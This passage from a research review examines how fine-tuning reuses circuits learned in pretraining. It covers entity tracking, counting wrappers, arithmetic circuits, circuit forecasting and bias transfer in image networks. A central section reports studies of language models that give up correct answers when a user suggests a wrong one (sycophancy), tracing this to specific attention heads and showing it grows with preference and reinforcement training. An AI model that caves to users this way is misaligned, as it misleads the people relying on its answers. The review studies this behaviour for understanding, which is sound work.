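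Prakash and colleagues then repeated the copying tests on the same heads in the fine-tuned models. Each group of heads kept its role, and the value fetchers got better at theirs, by 20% in Goat-7B.

### Where the improvement came from

To locate the improvement, they copied head outputs from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B while both models processed the same problem. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's full accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. Llama-7B could therefore use activations from models fine-tuned from it without converting them, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed how the circuit encodes positions and objects.

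The result for the value fetchers is weaker evidence than it seems of where the gain from fine-tuning arises. The value fetchers act last, so their outputs in Goat-7B already reflect any improvement in earlier steps. Copying those outputs would give the right answer even if the value fetchers' own weights had never changed. The result for the position transmitters is better evidence, because it shows that part of the gain arises before the final step.

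Prakash and colleagues also searched from scratch for each arithmetic model's own circuit and found 175 heads in both. They describe these larger circuits as approximately containing the original one, with new components added by fine-tuning, but the match is looser than that suggests. Goat-7B's circuit includes 54 of the original 72 heads in their original groups. Five of the missing value fetchers appear in Goat-7B's circuit as position transmitters at the same word, but four of those five are value fetchers in FLoat-7B. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the search and not from the models.

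The idea that fine-tuning added components also needs qualifying. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cutoff, and Prakash and colleagues considered 200 candidates for each arithmetic model but only 90 for Llama-7B. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the 175 heads from Goat-7B's circuit in the untuned Llama-7B. Without any training, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, closing 11 points of the 16-point gap between the models. The extra heads could evidently already do useful work in the base model. The researchers suspect that accuracy rose because ablation removed other heads that were interfering with the right answer.

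Removing all seven position transmitters reduced the original 72-head circuit to 2% accuracy when it ran in isolation, but the full Llama-7B model still reached 23%. Heads outside the circuit must have compensated for part of the loss.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning a model on the same task they analysed. In this task, indirect object identification, a text describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. GPT-2, a small language model, does this correctly about 98% of the time before any fine-tuning. Further training on the task amplified the existing mechanism, while training on corrupted examples changed only parts of it. Retraining on the original data then moved the mechanism back towards its earlier form, an effect they call neuroplasticity.

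### Wrappers around intact capabilities

Jain and colleagues designed the pretraining themselves, so they didn't have to infer what their models had learned from it, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama-7B. They trained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with special tokens before each string to set the task. One task was to count a particular letter. In one version of the data, 99.9% of the counting problems were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. The share for b was 10% in a second version and 30% in a third. They then fine-tuned every model to count only b.

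Jain and colleagues planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making the number of b's always one more than the number of a's. A model that can already count a's then only needs to add one to get the number of b's. The researchers call a small learned change of this kind a wrapper. If f is the inherited capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), so it still computes f.

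Their clearest evidence comes from deleting neurons. In models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and reduced accuracy at counting b, so those neurons apparently held the wrapper. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the layers of most fine-tuned models.

A third test was to train the fine-tuned models to count a again and see how quickly the skill returned. Models that had often counted b in pretraining had not needed a wrapper, and they recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates. Models that had rarely counted b had a wrapped capability and took about 3,000. That is two-thirds of the 4,500 updates, at a higher learning rate, that a model pretrained to count b instead of a needed to learn to count a. For wrapped capabilities, the deletion experiment is therefore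 stronger evidence of persistence than the speed of revival.

Whether a wrapper forms depends on the skills learned in pretraining, the fine-tuning data and the learning rate. Jain and colleagues found one when the base model lacked the skill it needed but had another that worked through a shortcut, and the learning rate was about a hundredth of the pretraining average. When the base model could already count b well, fine-tuning mostly strengthened that skill, provided the shortcut did not hold in every example. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, fine-tuning could do more damage, and the number of a's became harder to read in models that had rarely counted b. In separate transformers with a counting program written directly into their weights, attention moved away from a only when the researchers combined this higher rate with data containing no shortcut.

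Researchers tested this idea on small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models to include plot twists on request, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. Some models never really stopped. One still put a twist in 44% of its stories after fine-tuning, so its quick recovery is weak evidence of hidden capabilities. A fairer test compares a model whose rate had fallen to 12% with a control model that had the same rate but had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of retraining, the first model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 updates the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. Something left over from pretraining sped up relearning, but these numbers alone don't establish that the old component survived whole.

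### Tasks the base model can barely do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier work had mostly studied tasks the base model already did well, where fine-tuning had little to add. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. With full fine-tuning, their main model, Pythia-1.4B, improved from 18.3% to 79.2% on sums with numbers up to 300 and from 15.7% to 91.5% on sequences.

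They described each circuit as nodes, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, joined by edges that carry one node's output to another. Testing every edge by patching would take too long, so they estimated its effect from gradients:

score ≈ (corrupted signal − clean signal) · average gradient of the loss

The method averages the gradient over five points between the clean and the corrupted signal. If the signal changes by 2 and the average gradient is 0.3, the estimated increase in loss from corrupting the edge is 0.6. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint in a series, then counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit from one checkpoint to the next, as a share of the number in the initial circuit.

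Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other parameter-efficient methods, and in two larger models. The changes shrank as training went on and accuracy levelled off.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of how the circuit is defined. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If fine-tuning replaced 30% of edges at random, a node with 20 edges would lose all of them with probability 0.3²⁰, less than one in twenty billion. Nodes with only one or two edges drop out more easily, but an edge count will nearly always show more change than a node count. A fixed cutoff for including edges widens the gap, because a slight change in how strongly one head's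 output affects another can add or remove an edge. Considerable edge turnover is therefore compatible with the small movements that Yu and colleagues measured in the leading weight directions.

The starting circuits are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that even before fine-tuning, the circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour well, with scores of at least 70% and mostly above 80%. But a circuit that reproduces a model with 18% accuracy mostly reproduces wrong answers, so it may not be an early version of an addition circuit. If so, a large change in its edges would mean that the model had learned a method for addition without losing an inherited function.

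The edge changes seem to track something that matters for learning. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, against 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On sequences it was 92.2% against 81.7%, but on multiplication and division the two methods differed by only half a point.

### Predicting the circuit before training

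Wang and colleagues could choose those layers only after a full fine-tuning run had shown where the edges changed. Other methods choose which weights to train by finding the task's circuit in the base model, which assumes that the same parts will matter after fine-tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption, arguing that a circuit found in the current weights does not yet reflect the changes that training will make. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, three of the same researchers, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), then tried to predict the circuit that training would produce.

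They begin with a trial run on 1% of the fine-tuning data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the base weights θ by a tiny amount Δθ, which they take as the direction training will follow. They then estimate how important each component will be at the end:

future score ≈ present score + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

S measures how quickly a component's score changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further than the trial run the forecast goes. To estimate the change in score, the formula averages the rates of change at the two ends of the path and multiplies the result by the distance. This assumes that training continues in roughly the direction of the trial run.

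Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with fully fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on four tasks, including indirect object identification and choosing a gendered pronoun. They ranked both whole weight matrices and individual weights, then counted how many of the tuned model's 50 most important parts each method identified. Rankings from the base model identified between 9 and 13 of the 50, while the forecasts identified between 14 and 18. Two random selections of 50 from 2,000 parts would share only one or two, so the base model's circuit is informative, but it misses most of the tuned model's top 50.

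The overlap in the top 50 parts can be low even if the most important parts persist. In the forecasts, the ten highest-ranked parts accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect. If all ten had carried over from the base model and the other 40 had not, the overlap would be 10 of 50, about the same as for the base rankings. Chen and colleagues' output comparison is some evidence against this reading, because circuits from the base model also matched the tuned circuit's outputs less closely than the forecast circuits did on all four tasks. But they don't report how closely two fully fine-tuned models would agree if only the random seed differed, so it's unclear how much of the mismatch is a real shift and how much is unstable ranking.

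For these forecasts, Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched the fully tuned model, so the reported overlap overstates what someone could predict before training.

Their training experiments are more persuasive evidence that relying on the old circuit lowers accuracy in practice. When they updated only the 20% of weights ranked highest, accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic was 98.8% with the forecast, 55.8% with the base model's ranking, and 43.8% with weights chosen at random. On logic problems, the base model's ranking did no better than random selection, at 87.5% against 88.3%. These tasks all have single-token answers, and the method has not yet been shown to work for longer text.

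### How far prior competence explains the difference

| Study | Task examined | Used for fine-tuning? | Base accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Tracking boxes | No | 66% | Old circuit recovers 88–97% of tuned accuracy |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Indirect objects | Yes | About 98% | Existing mechanism grows stronger |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Yes | 10–47% | Edges change two to three times as fast as nodes |
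| Chen and colleagues | Indirect objects and three others | Yes | Well above zero on at least three | Base ranking finds 9–13 of the top 50 parts |

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether the base model can already do the task. If it can, fine-tuning strengthens the existing circuit, and if it can't, fine-tuning has to build one. The counting experiments support this most directly, because Jain and colleagues varied how much practice the model had in pretraining and kept the rest of the design the same. The forecasts also provide some support. Values of K from 10 to 80 worked well on tasks where Mistral-7B began near zero, but the best values were between 0 and 10 on tasks it could partly do, apparently because its circuits needed to change less.

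Prior competence doesn't fully explain whether components keep their roles. Mistral-7B was already relatively good at indirect object identification before fine-tuning, yet the base model's ranking included only 10 to 13 of the tuned model's top 50 components. Chhabra and colleagues had found amplification on the same task in GPT-2.

Differences in measurement may explain more of this disagreement than differences between the models. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit could do the task in the fine-tuned model, and in Goat-7B it recovered 89% of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the new circuit overlapped with the old one. By that measure, the overlap in Goat-7B is 54 of 175 heads, or 31%, which is not far above the 18 to 26% in Mistral-7B. Goat-7B therefore looks largely unchanged by the first measure and heavily changed by the second. Both results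 are accurate, because an inherited circuit can keep working while fine-tuning brings many other components into use.

The studies also differ in whether training targeted the task. Training on arithmetic did not directly reward a new way of tracking boxes, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their models on the same problems they examined. Training on the task itself could rearrange circuits more, even when models start with equal accuracy. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune checkpoints from before and after the model learned the task in a single pretraining run, then compare their circuits using one method and several random seeds.

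Such a test would also need to check what each component does, because Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured only which components matter. Prakash and colleagues checked what components do, but only on a task that Llama-7B could already do two-thirds of the time. For tasks the base model fails, we don't yet know whether the heads that stay in the circuit still do what they did before fine-tuning.

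## Whether inherited components decide the fine-tuned model's answers

Even if an inherited circuit performs the same function after fine-tuning, the model's answers may not depend on it. The most detailed causal test so far concerns language models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, argue that the attention heads responsible for this behavior already exist after pretraining, and that later training changes when and how strongly the model uses them. A common alternative explanation is that training on human preferences teaches models to agree, because people prefer answers that agree with them.

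### Eight heads that reverse most changed answers

Gupta and colleagues use two versions of each multiple-choice question. The second adds a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The simplest cue is a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The other three main cues are a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about option B, and an earlier example that pairs the same question with the wrong answer.

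A model caves on a question if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option when the cue is present. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without the cue and switches to the cued option on 20 of those 80, its caving rate is 25%. Chat models' caving rates ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. Gupta and colleagues also measured susceptibility, the rise in the cued option's probability, which captures shifts too small to change the answer.

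To find the heads responsible, they patched activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For each question where a model had caved, they replaced one head's output with its output on the uncued version and checked whether this restored the correct answer. They ranked the heads by how often it did. Then they patched the top eight together on cases that, except for a few in Llama, they had not used for the ranking.

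In three of the five models, the eight heads reversed most of the changed answers: 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2b, a set of seven heads reversed 80% of the changes that followed a user's suggestion. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed 44% and the top sixteen reversed 58%.

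A set of eight heads could work for all four cues because it contains a couple for each. Gupta and colleagues therefore chose heads using three cue types and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 81 to 98% of the changed answers in Llama and 60 to 75% in Gemma-2-9B. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise found that three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, use largely overlapping sets of heads. But ablating the most specialised heads for one kind disrupted less than 5% of their layer's causal effect, so most of the computation happened elsewhere.

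The cues may share heads simply because every question in the main test ends with the choice of a letter, and earlier studies had found heads that make that choice. Patching such heads with their uncued outputs would restore the correct letter whatever had caused the wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with these answer-selection heads. When they asked for the text of an option and used a cue that named no letter, the patch reversed only 20% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 15% in Llama, though random heads reversed under 4%. The answers depend on these heads whether the heads follow cues or select letters, but "cue-following circuit" may be too specific a name for them.

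Ablation gave a different result from patching. In four of five models, mean-ablating the most effective single head lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. No single head seems necessary for caving, probably because other heads can produce the same effect.

Gupta and colleagues also sorted heads into readers, which attend most often to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which mostly attend elsewhere but reverse many changed answers when patched. There is little evidence that, as the names suggest, readers pick up the cue and writers pass it on. A head may attend to the letter B because the model is already about to answer B. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when the researchers held the writers at their cued values. Patching three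 random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and 3 with the writers held. The writers apparently relay whatever reaches them, from readers or from other heads.

### Signs that the heads come from pretraining

If alignment training had built the habit into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the aligned model. A head's query weights determine what it attends to, and its output weights determine what it passes to later layers.

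The copy barely changed how often the models gave the cued answer. One of the aligned models was Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which other researchers had made from the Llama-3.1-8B base by supervised fine-tuning. On a set of prompts chosen because a chat model had given in to the cue on them, it gave the cued answer 80% of the time before the copy and 81–82% after it. For Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to 95–99%.

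This null result would mean little if copying weights never affected caving, so Gupta and colleagues ran a positive control in the opposite direction. Copying the first twelve layers of Tulu-3-8B-SFT into the base model raised the share of cued answers from 21% to 90%. Copying only the feed-forward parts of the first two layers raised it to 57%. The control copied many more weights than the six heads contain, so it doesn't show that the head copy would have detected a small change. It does suggest that much of the difference between the two models lies in the first twelve layers, while the six heads are in layers 15 to 20.

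The base models also abandon correct answers under pressure when the prompt is in a format they can handle. Chat models receive prompts in a template with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Most base models rarely answer multiple-choice questions correctly in that template, so they have few correct answers to abandon, and plain text gives a fairer comparison.

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
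|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

*Caving rates on questions that both versions of a model answer correctly without the cue, from Gupta and colleagues.*

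In chat format, fine-tuning seems to increase caving in four of the six models. In plain text it does so only in OLMo-2-7B, and that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Four models caved significantly less after fine-tuning. Someone who compared Llama's two versions only in chat format would conclude from 40 questions that alignment had created the caving from nothing.

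### A short run activates the heads in chat format

The Llama base model needed only 50 updates of fine-tuning to start giving the cued answer in chat format as well. Gupta and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. It then gave the cued answer on 86 to 94% of the test prompts, depending on which 200 examples it was trained on. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was trained on 939,000 examples, gave the cued answer on 80%. Even when the 200 examples were programming examples, the Llama model gave the cued answer on 81 to 91%.

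The same heads were largely responsible for the new caving. Intervening on the eight heads that Gupta and colleagues had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model, reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers in the models tuned on assistant examples and 37 to 58% in those tuned on code. Intervening on random sets of heads reversed at most 4%.

In these runs, stopping after 50 updates was already too late to avoid the habit of following a cue. The training data did not reward this habit, so there were no bad examples to filter out.

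Part of the rise occurs because any chat training teaches the base model to answer at all. In chat format, it answers only about 3% of the uncued questions correctly. To separate this effect from the rest of the rise, Gupta and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put eight ordinary exchanges before each question, written either as chat turns or as plain question-and-answer pairs. On the 41 items that the base model answered correctly in both formats, it caved on 19 after the chat turns and on none after the plain pairs. Something about the chat structure therefore matters beyond the ability to answer. But the 41 items came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

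The same set-up gives the most direct evidence that the heads came from pretraining, because the base model had not been fine-tuned. The researchers used the chat model to choose three readers and three writers. Patching these six heads in the base model reversed 53% of the answer changes that the chat turns caused, compared with an average of 2% for random sets of six. Patching only the writers reversed 48%, and patching only the readers reversed 2%.

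Adding a single vector to the base model could also activate the habit of caving to cues. Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations of Tulu-3-8B-SFT and the base model at layer 12, using prompts without cues, and added it to the base model at the last token. The base model gave the cued answer on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT and 18% for the base model with a random vector of similar size. Without a cue, it still answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so the vector reproduced the habit but not the fine-tuned model's overall ability.

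### How reinforcement learning strengthens the effect

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from each later stage of training. Both are trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning, and then with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Susceptibility was higher after reinforcement learning than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, but reinforcement learning changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion version.

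To locate the difference, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the two checkpoints. An attention pattern records how much each head, at each position in the text, draws on every other position. They ran one checkpoint with the patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers just below the readers. All other computation used the model's own weights. They then calculated how far the swap had closed the gap in susceptibility S:

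M = (S after swap − S before swap) / (S of the other checkpoint − S before swap)

For example, if susceptibility is 0.30 after preference tuning and 0.36 after reinforcement learning, and the swap raises the 0.30 to 0.34, M is 0.04/0.06, about 67%. For cues that suggest an answer, M in the two directions of the swap was 72% and 73% in Tulu-3-8B, and 61% and 62% in OLMo-2-7B. The models still answered the uncued questions correctly.

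The swap does not show that reinforcement learning changed the weights of those six layers, because the imported patterns already reflect any changes in earlier layers. The same was true of the value fetchers' outputs that Prakash and colleagues copied between models. Adjusting attention to the cue at the three reader heads alone closed none of the gap in Tulu and a little over a third of it in OLMo.

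Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the six middle layers should close more than twice as much of the gap as any control set outside the middle and reader layers. This rule failed in Tulu because two random sets happened to include layer 17, which holds the main writer, and closed 63 to 74% of the gap. Twenty new random sets for each model, chosen to avoid that layer too, all closed less than 30%. These controls are less independent than the first ones because the researchers had noticed the importance of layer 17 on the same questions. In all, thirteen of the rules set in advance failed. The researchers report each failure, but their own project log is the only record of when they set the rules.

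The gap that the swap explains is also modest, with susceptibility rising by about 7 points between the two checkpoints on the main set of graded cues. Meta's chat model, which starts from the same base as Tulu-3-8B, is 15 to 16 points less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint. The choice of training recipe can therefore matter more than the reinforcement-learning stage, even when the inherited heads are the same.

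### Other formats and correct suggestions

The heads matter much less when the model answers open trivia questions in its own words. After the user stated a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, against 1.3 to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Patching had a larger effect when the user challenged a correct answer and the model withdrew it, restoring 75% of the answers in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama.

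The main tests also have the model answer without reasoning first. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, caving fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. It is unknown whether the same heads cause the caving that remains.

Disabling the mechanism would also make the model benefit less from correct suggestions. When Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength throughout Gemma-2-2b, they removed 75% of the caving that a wrong suggestion added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. The inherited mechanism seems to respond to hints in general, and a user's hint is often right.

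### Separating what the base model would compute

Gupta and colleagues had to find the relevant heads before they could test them. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) presents a measure that does not require this step. It uses both the base and fine-tuned models to estimate how much fine-tuning contributes to the processing of any single prompt.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which the next layer then reads. Call this vector xₗ when it reaches layer l of the fine-tuned model. The method feeds the same xₗ to the corresponding layer of the base model and compares the two outputs:

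Pₗ = output of the base model's layer l on xₗ

Fₗ = output of the fine-tuned model's layer l on xₗ, minus Pₗ

The fine-tuned model's next vector is then exactly xₗ + Pₗ + Fₗ. The tuning contribution adds up each part over all layers at the last token and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖ΣFₗ‖ / (‖ΣPₗ‖ + ‖ΣFₗ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The result is 0 if the fine-tuning parts add up to nothing and 1 if the base parts do.

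In a two-layer example adapted from the paper, a single number replaces the vector. The base model's first layer adds 1, and its second layer adds a copy of whatever it receives, so the model goes from 0 to 1 to 2. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds 0. Both models end at 2, so comparing only the final values would suggest that fine-tuning had done nothing. In the first layer, the base part is 1 and the fine-tuning part is 1. In the second, the base layer would add 2 to an input of 2, but the fine-tuned layer adds 0, so the parts are 2 and −2. The base parts total 3 and the fine-tuning parts total −1, which makes TuCo 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

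To check that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α between 0.75 and 1.25 in every layer. Raising α to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, choosing the best α for each subject significantly improved accuracy on 71% of subjects, so fine-tuning was a little too strong or too weak for many of them. The average gains were 1 to 3%.

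TuCo was also higher on chat prompts than on excerpts of web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen excerpt at least 89% of the time. Prompts designed to get around safety training tended to lower the score. One would expect this pattern if fine-tuning mostly affects the model's responses to inputs like those it was fine-tuned on, and the model otherwise behaves much like its base.

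Nuti and colleagues prove that a small fine-tuning contribution limits how far the final vectors of the two models can differ. The limit is too loose to be of much practical use because it contains the factor (1 + k)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and k is the most that a base layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With 32 layers and k = 1, this factor alone exceeds four billion. The limit also depends on the largest contribution at any stage of the network, whereas TuCo uses only the final total, in which opposite changes from different layers may have cancelled out.

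The split has another weakness, which matters more for inherited components. Pₗ is the base layer's output on the input that layer receives in the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning of earlier layers may have changed that input. If a fine-tuned model differed from its base only by adding, at layer 12, the vector that made the Llama base model give the cued answer, only the vector would count as the fine-tuning part. Everything the later layers did in response would count as the base model's. TuCo could therefore be low, even though the model would rarely have given the cued answer without the vector.

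For cued multiple-choice questions, the patching results suggest that inherited heads do much of the computation that produces the answer. The short training runs and the attention swap suggest that fine-tuning largely controls when the model uses those heads and how much they affect the answer. A single percentage cannot measure both the inherited heads' share of the computation and fine-tuning's control over it.

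### Inherited heads on unfamiliar tasks

A base model already follows hints, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning reuses the heads that do this. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) chose a task that GPT-2 was unlikely to have seen in its training text. Neuroscientists use a visual version of the task to study how animals make decisions. Each prompt names a context, either motion or colour, and gives numbers for the strength of the evidence for left and right. In the motion context, the model must pick the side with the stronger motion and ignore the colours.

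Lin fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 on this task and trained another GPT-2 from random weights. The second model needed ten times as many examples to perform equally well. Lin then switched off one attention head at a time. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy fell most when certain heads in later layers, such as 8, 9 and 11, were switched off. In the model trained from scratch, only switching off first-layer heads caused a large drop, and those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt.

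The two models evidently solved the task in different ways, which suggests that pretraining shaped the fine-tuned model's solution. The evidence that the later heads kept an inherited role is weaker. Lin inferred this from their generic-looking attention patterns, which the same heads in the model trained from scratch lacked. The ablations may also have damaged something other than the decision. The model could give an invalid response instead of choosing left or right, so some of the important heads may only help GPT-2 produce a well-formed answer. Lin notes that the study covers one task and that much of its evidence is qualitative.

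*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) freezes the pretrained weights, so they cannot change during training. The study takes layers from the language model Gemma 4 31B and trains only new parts around them. One task was to control a robot that manipulates cubes, using a single frozen layer. Over three training runs, the pretrained layer averaged a success rate of 60%, although one run failed completely. A layer with random weights reached about 1%.

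On English text, head 28 of this layer attends unusually strongly to earlier copies of the current word. Setting its output to zero in one trained robot controller reduced success from 19 of 30 attempts to 3, while zeroing a comparison head that scored low on copying reduced it to 14. In all five retrained controllers, zeroing head 28 did more damage than zeroing the comparison head, but only 1.8 times as much on average.

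Removing head 28 caused the fourth-most damage among the layer's 32 heads, so it was important but not unique. When Bektursun compared it with a head whose output weights were of similar size, the ratio fell to 1.2. Much of the damage may therefore reflect how strongly the head affects the network, regardless of what it computes. Within the layer, removing heads that scored higher on copying in English tended to cause less damage.

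Further tests on bit strings used several frozen layers and four heads that the study had singled out. Patching these heads one at a time from another input did not make the model give that input's answer, and keeping only these four heads reduced the model to chance performance. On a memory task, removing all four raised the error rate only from 5% to 7%. All of this evidence comes from a single language model. Because the weights were frozen, the newly trained parts could influence head 28 only through the input they gave the layer and how they used its output. That was enough to make the head important for controlling a robot, but there is no good evidence that it did the same job there as in English text.

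## How inherited biases respond to the fine-tuning data

Gupta and colleagues started from finished models and had to infer which tendencies came from pretraining. Researchers can avoid this inference by adding a bias to the pretraining data themselves, fine-tuning on data they have chosen, and measuring how much of the bias remains. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers and found that inherited biases often survive fine-tuning, an effect they called bias transfer.

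### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, so the square became a cue for "dog". They trained one ResNet-18 image network on the altered dataset and another on the original. They then fine-tuned both for other tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or food. No picture in the fine-tuning data contained the square.

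To measure the bias, they took the test pictures that a fine-tuned network classified correctly and added the square to each one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that the network then got wrong:

ASR = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y],

where C is the network, x a picture, y its correct label and T the operation that adds the square. If a network classifies 900 pictures correctly and the square spoils 180 of them, the rate is 20%. The square might spoil a prediction just by covering something important, so the evidence of inheritance is the difference between the rates of the two networks.

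In one version of the experiment, Salman and colleagues replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, keeping the layers below it frozen. The network with the altered pretraining was more sensitive to the square on every target dataset. The new layer started from random weights, so the bias must have reached it through the activations of the frozen layers. When they trained all the layers instead, the bias still transferred, but less of it. Even this weaker effect may be partly due to the choice of network, since in a test on CIFAR-10 the other architectures they tried were more robust than ResNet-18 when all layers were trained.

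Adding the square to more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after fine-tuning showed no clear trend. The strength of a bias in a base model is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it survives fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to fine-tuning pictures at random across all classes, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This worked when all layers were trainable, but part of the bias remained when only the last layer was.

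This is probably because a last layer can only reweight the features it receives. Suppose one frozen feature responds to both fur and the square. Giving that feature zero weight removes its response to the square but also loses useful information about fur. Training the lower layers can split fur and the square into separate features. Freezing those layers does less harm when the features are already separate, as they apparently were when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on Waterbirds.

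### People, age and chain-link fences

The yellow square was an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with cues that occur naturally. In the first case, they trained a network to tell dogs from cats on MS-COCO pictures in which people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. The final network was still much more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether they had fine-tuned all the layers or only the last.

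The second case used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network was pretrained to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, and it learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young". Fine-tuning on women alone, half of them old, did not remove the association, which one might expect because gender never varies in that data. But the association also survived fine-tuning on 2,500 faces from each of the four groups, even with all layers trainable. Balanced data had removed the effect of the square under the same conditions.

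In the third case, the pretraining data had not been tampered with. An ordinary ImageNet network tends to predict "chainlink fence" for a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" for a yellow circle. CIFAR-10 has no class for either object, but when Salman and colleagues laid these patterns over CIFAR-10 test pictures, the predictions of networks fine-tuned from ImageNet still shifted heavily towards particular classes. The predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch hardly changed.

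### Correcting a bias with a small dataset

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that biases can transfer but are much more optimistic about removing them. They always trained every layer of their ResNet-50 networks. Their main measure was the gap between women and men in false positives, such as predicting bags under the eyes of someone who has none.

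To isolate the effect of pretraining, one experiment compared a network pretrained to classify gender in CelebA with three control networks pretrained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. All four were fine-tuned on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 facial attributes. On seven attributes, the gender network ended up no more biased than the controls. On the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), its inherited sensitivity to gender affected its bias after fine-tuning.

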